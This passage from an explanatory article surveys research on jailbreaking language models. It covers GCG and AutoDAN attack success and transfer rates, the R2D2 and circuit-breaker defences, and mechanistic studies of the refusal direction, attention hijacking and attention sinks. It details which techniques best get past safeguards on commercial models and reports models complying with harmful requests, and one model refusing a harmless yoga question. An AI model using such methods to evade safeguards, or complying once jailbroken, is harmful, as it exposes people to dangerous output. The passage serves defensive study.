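This is 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1, so the model learns to make the opening unlikely. Another part rewards a fixed refusal, and a third trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. R2D2 regularly replaces some of the suffixes to keep the pool varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

On HarmBench, GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 69.5% against Zephyr, a model with the same base. AutoDAN's success rate was also lower, at 17.0% compared with 75.0%, although R2D2 never trained on AutoDAN. The protection was much weaker against attacks that differ more from GCG, such as TAP, which still succeeded 60.8% of the time.

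The training also made the model somewhat worse at conversation. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a standard test, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. The loss would be much larger measured against the 7.6 that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported for the same Mistral model in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

Circuit breakers work on the model's internal activations instead of its refusals. During training, the model processes harmful answers, and the loss pushes the resulting activations towards a right angle to the ones it had before. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The aim is for the model to be unable to continue a harmful answer even after an attacker has got it started. Zou, Phan and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench requests:

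| Model | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.7% | 93.4% |
| Mistral 7B, R2D2 | 7.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Circuit breakers barely changed the models' MT-Bench scores. Without them, AutoDAN again did slightly better than GCG on a weakly defended model and much worse on a more strongly defended one, although this study shares several authors with HarmBench.

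Later tests were less favourable to circuit breakers. In one, Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG succeeded much more often on the protected Llama 3 by optimising the judged harmfulness of the response instead of an affirmative opening.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) attacked the embeddings directly. In the original tests, embedding attacks had succeeded 15.7% of the time on the protected Mistral and 9.6% on the protected Llama 3. Three simple changes, including a different optimiser setting and sampling several answers per attack, raised the success rate to 100% on both. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the result matters mainly for open models.

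## How often the prompts work on other models

On commercial models, published transfer rates range from 0% to 87% for GCG and from under 1% to 96% for AutoDAN. The rate depends mainly on the target model and on how many suffixes or prefixes the attacker can try for each request.

### GCG on the commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues tried their three multi-model suffixes, two from Vicuna alone and one from Vicuna and Guanaco, on 388 AdvBench requests that the search hadn't used. They also joined all three into one long suffix. These are the success rates:

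| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
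| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts an attack as successful if at least one suffix worked, so it describes an attacker who keeps trying. The paper's text also gives rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match its table. With one short suffix, the rate was below 50% on every model. Joining the suffixes helped a lot on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often couldn't parse such a long string and responded with a request for clarification.

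On GPT-4, the suffixes tended to work on the same requests. If the three suffixes with their own rows had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758 = 65% of the requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix, so some requests were evidently much easier to jailbreak than others.

PaLM 2's figures aren't comparable with the rest. The GPT and Claude models answered each prompt once, with randomness turned off. PaLM 2 gave eight randomly sampled answers to each prompt, and one harmful answer counted as a success. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 34% of requests would succeed ($1-0.95^8$), which is close to PaLM 2's rates for single suffixes. In the last row, PaLM 2 had up to 32 answers per request.

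Some open models were easier targets. On several that were not used in the search, at least one of the three suffixes worked almost every time. Pythia-12B was one of these models, although asking it to start with "Sure, here's" worked about as well. The suffixes worked noticeably less often on ChatGLM-6B, another open model.

Rewording failed requests by hand raised the success rates further. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work.

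### Overfitting to the source model

A longer GCG search can produce a suffix that transfers less well. Zou and colleagues tracked a suffix over 500 steps as GCG optimised it on the Vicuna and Guanaco models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the suffix worked increasingly often on black-box models. The loss then levelled off, and the suffix began to work less often on the black-box models. The researchers took this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to details of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models don't share.

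The suffix with the lowest loss therefore isn't always the best one to try on other models, but the team chose its suffixes by lowest loss. A shorter search might have raised some of the rates in the table. An attacker would find it hard to exploit this, because the loss on the source models is at best a rough guide to when to stop. Finding the best stopping point would require trying suffixes from different steps on the target itself.

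### AutoDAN's transfer test

Liu and colleagues made a separate jailbreak for each AdvBench request on one source model, then sent the same jailbreak and request to other models. These are the success rates by phrase list:

| Target model | Source model | GCG | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.5% | 73.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | 14.0% | 73.7% |
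| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Guanaco-7B | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | Vicuna-7B | 7.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.04% | 0.8% |

AutoDAN transferred far better than GCG to Vicuna, Guanaco and GPT-3.5. Both attacks did badly on Llama-2 and almost always failed on GPT-4. (GCG's rate on GPT-4 is probably a misprint, since a single success in 520 requests would be 0.19%.)

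Among the open models, the success rate depended almost entirely on how easy the target was to jailbreak, and surprisingly little on which model the prompts were developed on. AutoDAN prefixes from Vicuna and from Llama-2-Chat worked about equally often on Guanaco, even though Vicuna and Guanaco are fine-tuned versions of the same model and Llama-2-Chat had much more safety training.

Liu and colleagues suspect that GCG overfits because it follows the source model's gradients, and that readable text like AutoDAN's is more likely to exploit flaws that language models share. AutoDAN may also transfer better because it starts from a handwritten prompt that already had some success on Vicuna and Guanaco.

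The handwritten DAN prompt that AutoDAN starts from can't explain its results on GPT-3.5. The original prompt succeeded there only 0.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the prefixes AutoDAN evolved on Llama-2. A version of AutoDAN that doesn't use the DAN prompt still reached 30.2%, nearly twice GCG's rate. Readable text therefore seems to transfer better, but AutoDAN's prefixes are also much longer than GCG's suffixes, and the experiment can't separate the effects of length and readability.

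GCG would probably have done better with suffixes made from many requests and several source models. Zou and colleagues made suffixes this way, and they reached 34.3% and 47.4% on the same version of GPT-3.5, much better than 7.3% or 16.5% but still below AutoDAN.

### Transfer between thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the most thorough test of GCG's transfer between open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. (In the first title, "universal" means working on every model rather than on every request.) They made 63 suffixes, three for each of 21 source models or groups of models, using 25 varied AdvBench requests. Their main experiments tested the suffixes on 13 open models and used Llama Guard to judge the responses.

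Instead of the plain ASR, they reported how much each suffix raised it:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max(0,\ \text{ASR with suffix}-\text{ASR without suffix})$$

The subtraction matters for weakly defended models. In their tests, Guanaco-7B gave harmful answers to 16% of AdvBench requests with no suffix. GCG's 12% success rate on Guanaco in the AutoDAN paper could therefore come entirely from requests that Guanaco would have answered anyway, although the two sets of tests used different judges and different sets of requests.

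Meade and colleagues first recreated the kinds of suffix that had worked best for Zou and colleagues. These had some effect on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, depending on the source. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta, which had all gone through preference optimisation. Even when the researchers picked the most successful source for each target, they saw almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta.

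Using a preference-optimised model as the source didn't help either. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and suffixes from the 13B version failed on the 7B. These failures provide little evidence that even closely related models have different weaknesses, because many of the suffixes hadn't worked on their own source model. Those made for the 13B version raised its ASR by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three got no harmful answers from it after 24 hours of searching.

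The researchers attribute much of the difference between target models to the type of safety training. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five sets. But GCG jailbroke it within a few steps, so learning to imitate refusals had not made it robust. Suffixes also transferred readily to some other models that had learned to refuse only from examples, such as Koala-7B.

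Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenChat-3.5 resisted many of the suffixes without it, and GPT-3.5 was easy to jailbreak despite having it. System prompts also helped some of the open models. Llama-2, Starling and OpenChat ran with instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content, whereas the system prompts for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT didn't mention safety. But the fine-tuned Llama 2 models were also trained with the safety prompt, and Gemma was robust without any system prompt.

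Other researchers have found more transfer to Llama-2. Biswas and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent instead of GCG to make suffixes on Vicuna, and these worked 16.5% of the time on Llama-2. Suffixes made for Llama-2 itself did only slightly better, at 20.5%. On Mistral, the Vicuna suffixes succeeded 49.0% of the time and the Llama-2 suffixes 47.0%, but those rates include requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix.

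### The best suffix out of fifty

A few suffixes transfer much better than the rest, so an average can hide them. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on every request. This gave a grid of 2,500 answers, with a row for each request and a column for each suffix. The usual ASR for single-request suffixes covers only the diagonal, where each suffix is paired with the request it was made for. They also calculated the average over the whole grid and the success rate of the best suffix across all 50 requests.

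Surprisingly, a suffix made for a different request worked better, on average, than the suffix made for the request itself. On Llama-2, suffixes worked on the requests they were made for 34% of the time, while the best suffix worked on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

Huang and colleagues offer three reasons. The first is luck. When they ran GCG ten times for the same request with different random seeds, the suffixes varied greatly in how many requests they worked on. The second is the request used in the search, since some requests consistently led to better suffixes over those ten runs. Third, they suspect that the loss is a poor guide, so optimising directly for a request can produce a particularly bad suffix for it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* also reports that some GCG suffixes work on far more unseen requests than others.

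The same selection greatly increased transfer to some models, raising the rate from 50% to 94% on Vicuna and from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 improved but stayed fairly low. An earlier workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), gave results for 50 suffixes made on Llama-2. The best ones reached 86% on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

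These figures are optimistic for a real attack. For each pair of source and target models, the researchers chose the best suffix by looking at the target's answers, which takes 2,500 queries. They then tested it on the same 50 requests they had used to choose it, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

The results of Huang and colleagues conflict less with those of Meade and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of suffixes were highly universal and transferable. Suppose the share is 5%. An average over three random suffixes would usually show little transfer, because all three would be weak 86% of the time ($0.95^3$). A batch of 50 would contain at least one strong suffix 92% of the time ($1-0.95^{50}$). Meade and colleagues claim that most runs of GCG don't find a strong suffix and that suffixes from a given source don't work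 on most other models, but they don't deny that strong suffixes exist. Both teams also found it hard to transfer suffixes from other models to Llama-2.

### Why the published rates differ so much

GPT-3.5 appears in most of the studies, which makes it a useful test case. Here are GCG's rates on it:

| Study | Source | Requests used to make each suffix | Suffixes tried on each request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
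| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 1 | The one made for that request | 7.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | The one made for that request | 16.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3 | 1 | The best one out of 50 | 20% |
| Zou and colleagues | Two Vicunas | 25 | The better of two | 34.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Two Vicunas, two Guanacos | 25 | One | 47.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3 | 1 | All 50 | 70% |
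| Zou and colleagues | Both groups | 25 | Four, including the joined suffix | 86.6% |

Allowing more attempts has the largest effect. With 50 suffixes from Llama-3, the success rate is 20% for the best single suffix and 70% if an attack counts as successful when any of the 50 works. Using more requests and source models in the search seems to help too, although no row changes only those two things. Huang and colleagues suggest that choosing the best of 50 suffixes, each found with little compute, may be simpler and more effective than optimising one suffix on many requests.

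The judge and the choice of requests explain some of the remaining gap. When Meade and colleagues judged responses with a phrase list and used random AdvBench requests, as in the original experiment, they got rates similar to Zou and colleagues' on the four open models they checked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They therefore disagree with the original paper mostly about how far its results generalise, since Zou and colleagues had tested few open models trained with preference optimisation.

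The version of the model also matters. Zou and colleagues attacked the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% of the requests without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues found that requests to the June version succeeded less than 1% of the time even with jailbreaks. The two teams used different suffixes, but OpenAI had probably made the newer version refuse more often in general.

Companies can also block an attack without changing the model. Claude's chat interface appeared to have a filter that stopped some messages before they reached the model, and Huang and colleagues noticed something similar with OpenAI's o1. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. If the same suffixes fail in later tests, the reason may therefore be a patch for those particular strings.

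Direct comparisons don't support Zou and colleagues' suggestion that their suffixes may have done so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In Liu and colleagues' test, GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 less than half as often as suffixes from Llama-2. Biswas and colleagues found almost no difference, with success rates of 20.0% for suffixes from Vicuna and 21.0% for those from Llama-2. These tests used suffixes made for single requests, so Vicuna's training might still matter for suffixes made from many requests.

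### Whether the original attacks still transfer

GCG in its original form hardly works on the newer commercial models that researchers have tested, while AutoDAN still worked on many of them in early 2025. Huang and colleagues ran both on Llama-3 and tried the results on 50 new AdvBench requests, with a version of Llama Guard as the judge:

| Target model | GCG, best suffix | GCG, any of 50 | AutoDAN, best prompt | AutoDAN, any of 50 |
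|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 70% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | – | 14% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 2% | 60% | 68% |
| o3-mini | – | 0% | 28% | 38% |

GCG's 2% success rate is one request out of 50. Trying all 50 suffixes didn't help on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so a poor choice of suffix doesn't fully explain the weak result.

Llama-3 may have been a poor model for optimizing GCG suffixes, because the attack worked on only 2% of requests on Llama-3 itself. But Biswas and colleagues, who optimized their suffixes on Llama-2 and Vicuna, also reported "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude. They used a different search method but optimized for the same kind of affirmative opening in the model's response.

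AutoDAN also succeeded for only 2% of requests on Llama-3, yet one of the prompts it produced there worked for more than half of requests on GPT-4o. As in the 2023 tests, transfer depended more on the target model than on how well the attack worked on the source model. Some of this transfer may be due to the handwritten text AutoDAN starts from rather than to its search. AutoDAN's 14% on GPT-4 is higher than the 0.8% Liu and colleagues reported, perhaps because it is the result for the best of 50 prompts and a different judge scored it.

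Modified versions of both attacks transfer much better. Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, adds a second goal to the search, suppressing the source model's internal signal for refusing. With IRIS, the best GCG suffix from Llama-3 worked on 22% of requests on GPT-4o, and the best AutoDAN prompt worked on 76%. The AutoDAN version also reached 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. On HarmBench requests, which differ from those used in the search, it reached 56% on GPT-4o. GCG therefore fails on newer models partly because its original goal doesn't find weaknesses that these models still share with Llama-3.

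Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Guiding not Forcing* that the transfer of jailbreaks between models "remains limited", while *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "empirically well-established". Both descriptions fit the evidence, since transfer clearly happens but the ordinary GCG suffix is unreliable against a well-defended model.

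The newest models in these tests, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether the original AutoDAN works on the leading models of late 2026. GCG's record since GPT-4o gives little reason to expect the original GCG to work on them.

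## What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Most GCG suffixes work on only a few requests, but some work on many and occasionally on other models. Researchers have looked for the difference by measuring how suffixes affect a model's internal processing. The more effective suffixes weaken an internal refusal signal more, and they have more influence on the last few tokens the model reads before it replies. Most of the evidence concerns suffixes that work across many requests on a single model, with much less on transfer between models or on readable prefixes such as AutoDAN's.

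### Activations and attention

A language model passes each token's embedding through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers at any stage are called activations. Part of what a layer adds comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The rest comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between tokens.

Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At every position, a head scores each token up to that point and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, the same formula AutoDAN uses to choose parents. The head then adds up information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to 1, so if a suffix gets more attention, the rest of the prompt gets less. A token's influence also depends on the information the head takes from it, so a token with a large weight can still contribute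 very little.

The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that last token belongs to the fixed chat template, so a suffix can affect the first token of the reply only by changing the activations there.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple pattern in the activations that largely controls whether a model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens that follow the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

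$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the list of activations for request $t$ at one layer and one template token. Each pair of layer and token gives a different candidate, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

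If activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (3, 2) while harmless ones averaged (2, 2), the refusal direction would be (1, 0). Only the first number would then measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing.

To test whether the direction actually causes refusals, the team removed it from every activation in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models then answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

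Refusal doesn't depend entirely on this direction, though. When the researchers permanently removed it from Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 79.9% of the time with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one, which contains safety instructions. On Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. The researchers also say the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

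*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two refinements to the single-direction account of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Researchers still commonly use a single direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, extracted one from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing prompts that each model refused with prompts it answered.

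Arditi and colleagues also examined a single adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the refusal signal high, while the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the signal contributed much less with the adversarial suffix, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

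A study of one suffix on one model can't show what makes suffixes transfer, but later studies have tested both parts of the finding, the weaker refusal signal and the shift in attention, on many more suffixes.

### How far a suffix pushes the model from refusal

The largest of these studies is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which used four open models and 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. For each model, the researchers ran GCG 100 times per request with different random seeds, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the 99 other requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. A Llama 3 model classified the answers, and its labels matched a human's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

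The researchers tested whether three measurements predict success. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activations at the end of a request without a suffix, $\mathbf{a}'$ the activations with one, and $\mathbf{v}$ the refusal direction.

- Refusal connectivity, $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{v}\rangle$, is how far the request alone points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{v}\rangle-\langle\mathbf{a}',\mathbf{v}\rangle$, is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction.
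- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions, at right angles to refusal.

In the two-number example, suppose a harmful request has activations (3.2, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (2.1, 3). The refusal connectivity is 3.2, the suffix push is 3.2 − 2.1 = 1.1, and the orthogonal shift is 3 − 1 = 2. The first activation is now 2.1, close to the harmless average of 2, so the refusal signal has almost disappeared.

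The researchers put all three measurements into one logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. It also allowed for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being better in general. These are the coefficients, along with how much of the variation in success the measurements explain together:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.2 1B |
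|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Increasing a predictor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$, where $b$ is the predictor's coefficient. For push, this factor is about 3 on Llama 3.2 ($e^{1.06}$) and 37 on Llama 2 ($e^{3.61}$).

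A large increase in the odds can still leave success unlikely. For a request and suffix on Llama 2 with all three measurements at their averages, the regression gives a success probability of about 0.06%. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises that probability to about 2%.

Push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. Connectivity also varied most across requests on Vicuna, which answered some of them without any suffix.

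On Qwen and Llama 2, connectivity had no significant effect when it was the only measurement in the regression, but it had a clear negative effect once push was included. This makes sense because a request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a bigger push to reach the same point.

The evidence on orthogonal shift is much less consistent. Considered alone, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models. When the regression also included push, the effect of shift stayed positive on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes with a strong push probably also change the activations in other ways, which would make the shift look more important than it is.

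A suffix was slightly more likely to work on a request similar in meaning to the one it was made for, but this similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success. A suffix made for a request about hacking, for example, can also work on requests unrelated to computers.

### Limits of the push explanation

Nearly all of this evidence is about universality rather than transfer between models. The researchers analysed transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, push had a significant coefficient of 1.34, and refusal connectivity again made success less likely. In the other direction, none of the three measurements had a significant effect. The researchers think this is because Qwen's suffixes rarely worked on Llama 3.2, so there was little variation in success for the regression to explain.

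A correlation also can't show that push causes success, so the team tried two interventions. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times. Versions with a weaker refusal signal were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

In the second, they changed GCG's loss to reward push as well as the affirmative opening. They tested this on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests and six weights for the new term. The best weight raised the ASR from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the two worst lowered it to about 1%. Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised the ASR from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, but that test used only 2,000 combinations of suffix and request per weight, compared with 40,000 for push. Choosing the best of six weights after seeing the results also somewhat inflates both gains.

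IRIS, by Huang and colleagues, also suppresses the refusal signal and gave a much larger gain on GPT-4o. This is stronger evidence that weakening the signal helps a suffix transfer, although the gain is for the best of 50 suffixes rather than the average.

### Attention hijacking

Push measures a suffix's effect but doesn't explain how the suffix produces it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traced the effect to information that flows from the suffix to the final chat-template tokens. The researchers used two standard techniques to show that GCG depends on this route. Knockout blocks the flow between chosen tokens to see whether the behaviour disappears, and patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the behaviour appears there too.

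The team also gave each suffix a dominance score, which measures how much of the information reaching the template tokens comes from the suffix rather than from the rest of the prompt. GCG suffixes were unusually dominant, an effect the researchers call hijacking. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores. The correlation of 0.55 is clear, but other differences between suffixes could still matter. Suppressing the hijacking at least halved the attack's success, which is better evidence of a causal role than the correlation.

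Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the other side of this change, the attention that the request loses. If $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of attention that a head gives to the request by itself, and $p_{\text{during}}$ is the share at some point in the attack, the attention rate is

$$\text{attention rate}=\frac{p_{\text{during}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

They ran GCG for 2,000 steps on four open models, with 100 AdvBench requests and 60-token suffixes. On Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. It probably started below 1 because adding any text takes some attention away from the request. But the suffix stayed the same length, so the further fall must have come from GCG's choice of tokens. The rate also fell on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

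This kind of evidence is weaker than evidence from knockout experiments, because a loss of attention could accompany a jailbreak without causing it. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that studies of attention have usually assumed that the adversarial tokens come after the request. GCG can also work with the tokens before the request, where they are further from the template.

### Attention sinks

Meaningless tokens may attract so much attention partly because language models already attend to unimportant tokens. Models give a lot of attention to the first token of a text even when it carries no useful meaning, and such a token is called an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks in language models of all sizes and showed that they emerge during pretraining. Other tokens can also become sinks, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang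 and colleagues, describes a class of later sinks that behave differently from the first token.

According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Reducing these tokens' influence cut the attack's success rate by up to 84%, and increasing their influence raised it by up to 276%. Both are relative changes, so an 84% cut would lower a 50% success rate to 8%. These are also the largest effects reported, and the typical effect may be much smaller.

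The study traced the effect to the refusal direction. At each layer, the sink tokens change the activations along that direction, and the changes add up until little of the refusal signal remains. The results held for several models and methods of making suffixes. The researchers altered the sinks directly, so this is good evidence that sinks contribute to the attack and don't merely appear alongside it.

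### Whether these are one mechanism

The three accounts fit together fairly well. Suffix tokens attract attention, some of them by becoming attention sinks. The suffix then influences the template tokens more than the request does, so the heads that normally produce the refusal signal produce less of it. The activations end up closer to those of a harmless request, and the model begins to comply.

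Two pieces of evidence connect the steps. Arditi and colleagues found the shift in attention and the weaker refusal signal in the same heads, though for only one suffix. The work on sinks connects them to the refusal direction in several models. But the studies of push, hijacking and sinks used different measurements and sets of suffixes. The connection between the steps would be more convincing if the suffixes with the most push also had the highest dominance scores and the strongest sinks, and if removing the sinks also removed the push.

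There is also some doubt about how a suffix weakens the refusal signal in the attention heads. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found evidence of a more active effect than drawing attention away from the request, which would weaken the signal only by reducing the heads' attention to the harmful words. They ran successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and two other attacks on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the signal in each head.

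The attack lowered the signal in about 20 heads per model, mostly in the first few layers. The attacker's text caused the drop, contributing a median of about −1.5 standard deviations, while the words of the request contributed about as much to these heads as to others. The attacker's text therefore seems to work against refusal as well as compete with the request for attention.

To test whether these heads matter, Yin and colleagues artificially lowered the signal in them, with no jailbreak in the prompt. Changing eight heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95.0% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Changing about 20 randomly chosen heads made them comply with only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to jailbreak these models, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show every real attack works this way.

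Another group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the attacks than to plain harmful requests. Yin and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak bypasses the model's internal signs of harm without erasing them. The signs do weaken, however. In the middle layers, average activation strength under attack was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3.

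That conclusion agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) put more emphasis on the weakening, reporting in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's internal representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if the representation becomes weaker without disappearing. The two studies may also have measured different things, since a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can include both recognising harm and deciding to refuse.

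Ball and colleagues also found that a direction extracted from a model's activations on one class of jailbreaks could be used to make other classes less effective, even classes with very different wording. This suggests that different kinds of jailbreak may share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause.

### Whether readable prefixes work the same way

The main studies of push, hijacking and sinks all looked at suffixes, so their results may not apply to AutoDAN. Its prefixes are readable instructions placed before the request, and their meaning could change the reply in ways that gibberish can't.

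Hu and colleagues tested AutoDAN by replacing random parts of its finished prompts with the letter "x", from none of the text to all of it, and measuring attention each time. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received. This fits the idea that AutoDAN also draws attention away from the request. But ordinary prose may attract more attention than a row of x's whether or not it is a jailbreak. A better test would have compared AutoDAN's prefixes with harmless passages of the same length.

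Yin and colleagues also included AutoDAN, but they pooled its prompts with those of the other three attacks, so AutoDAN might differ from the average of the four. Only 2–3% of their roughly 10,000 attempts turned a refusal into a harmful answer, which left 378 pairs of prompts for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

Readable jailbreaks may rely less on hijacking. The hijacking study found that handwritten jailbreaks dominated the template tokens less than GCG suffixes did. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak, so its prefixes may behave similarly, but the study left other kinds of attack for future work. It is reasonable to think that GCG and AutoDAN both weaken the refusal signal, but less certain that they do so in the same way.

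### Defences that act on these mechanisms

If jailbreaks draw attention away from the request, changing how the model distributes attention might stop them. Hu and colleagues' defence, Attention Sharpening, divides the attention scores for the prompt by a number $T$ below 1 before converting them into weights. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. With $T=0.5$, for example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.69 and 0.31.

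The team collected prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and two other attacks that had already succeeded on four undefended models. They compared their defence with Token Highlighter, which uses gradients to find and weaken suspicious tokens, and SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt and combines the replies. The win rate shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary prompts over those of an older OpenAI model:

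| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Win rate on ordinary prompts |
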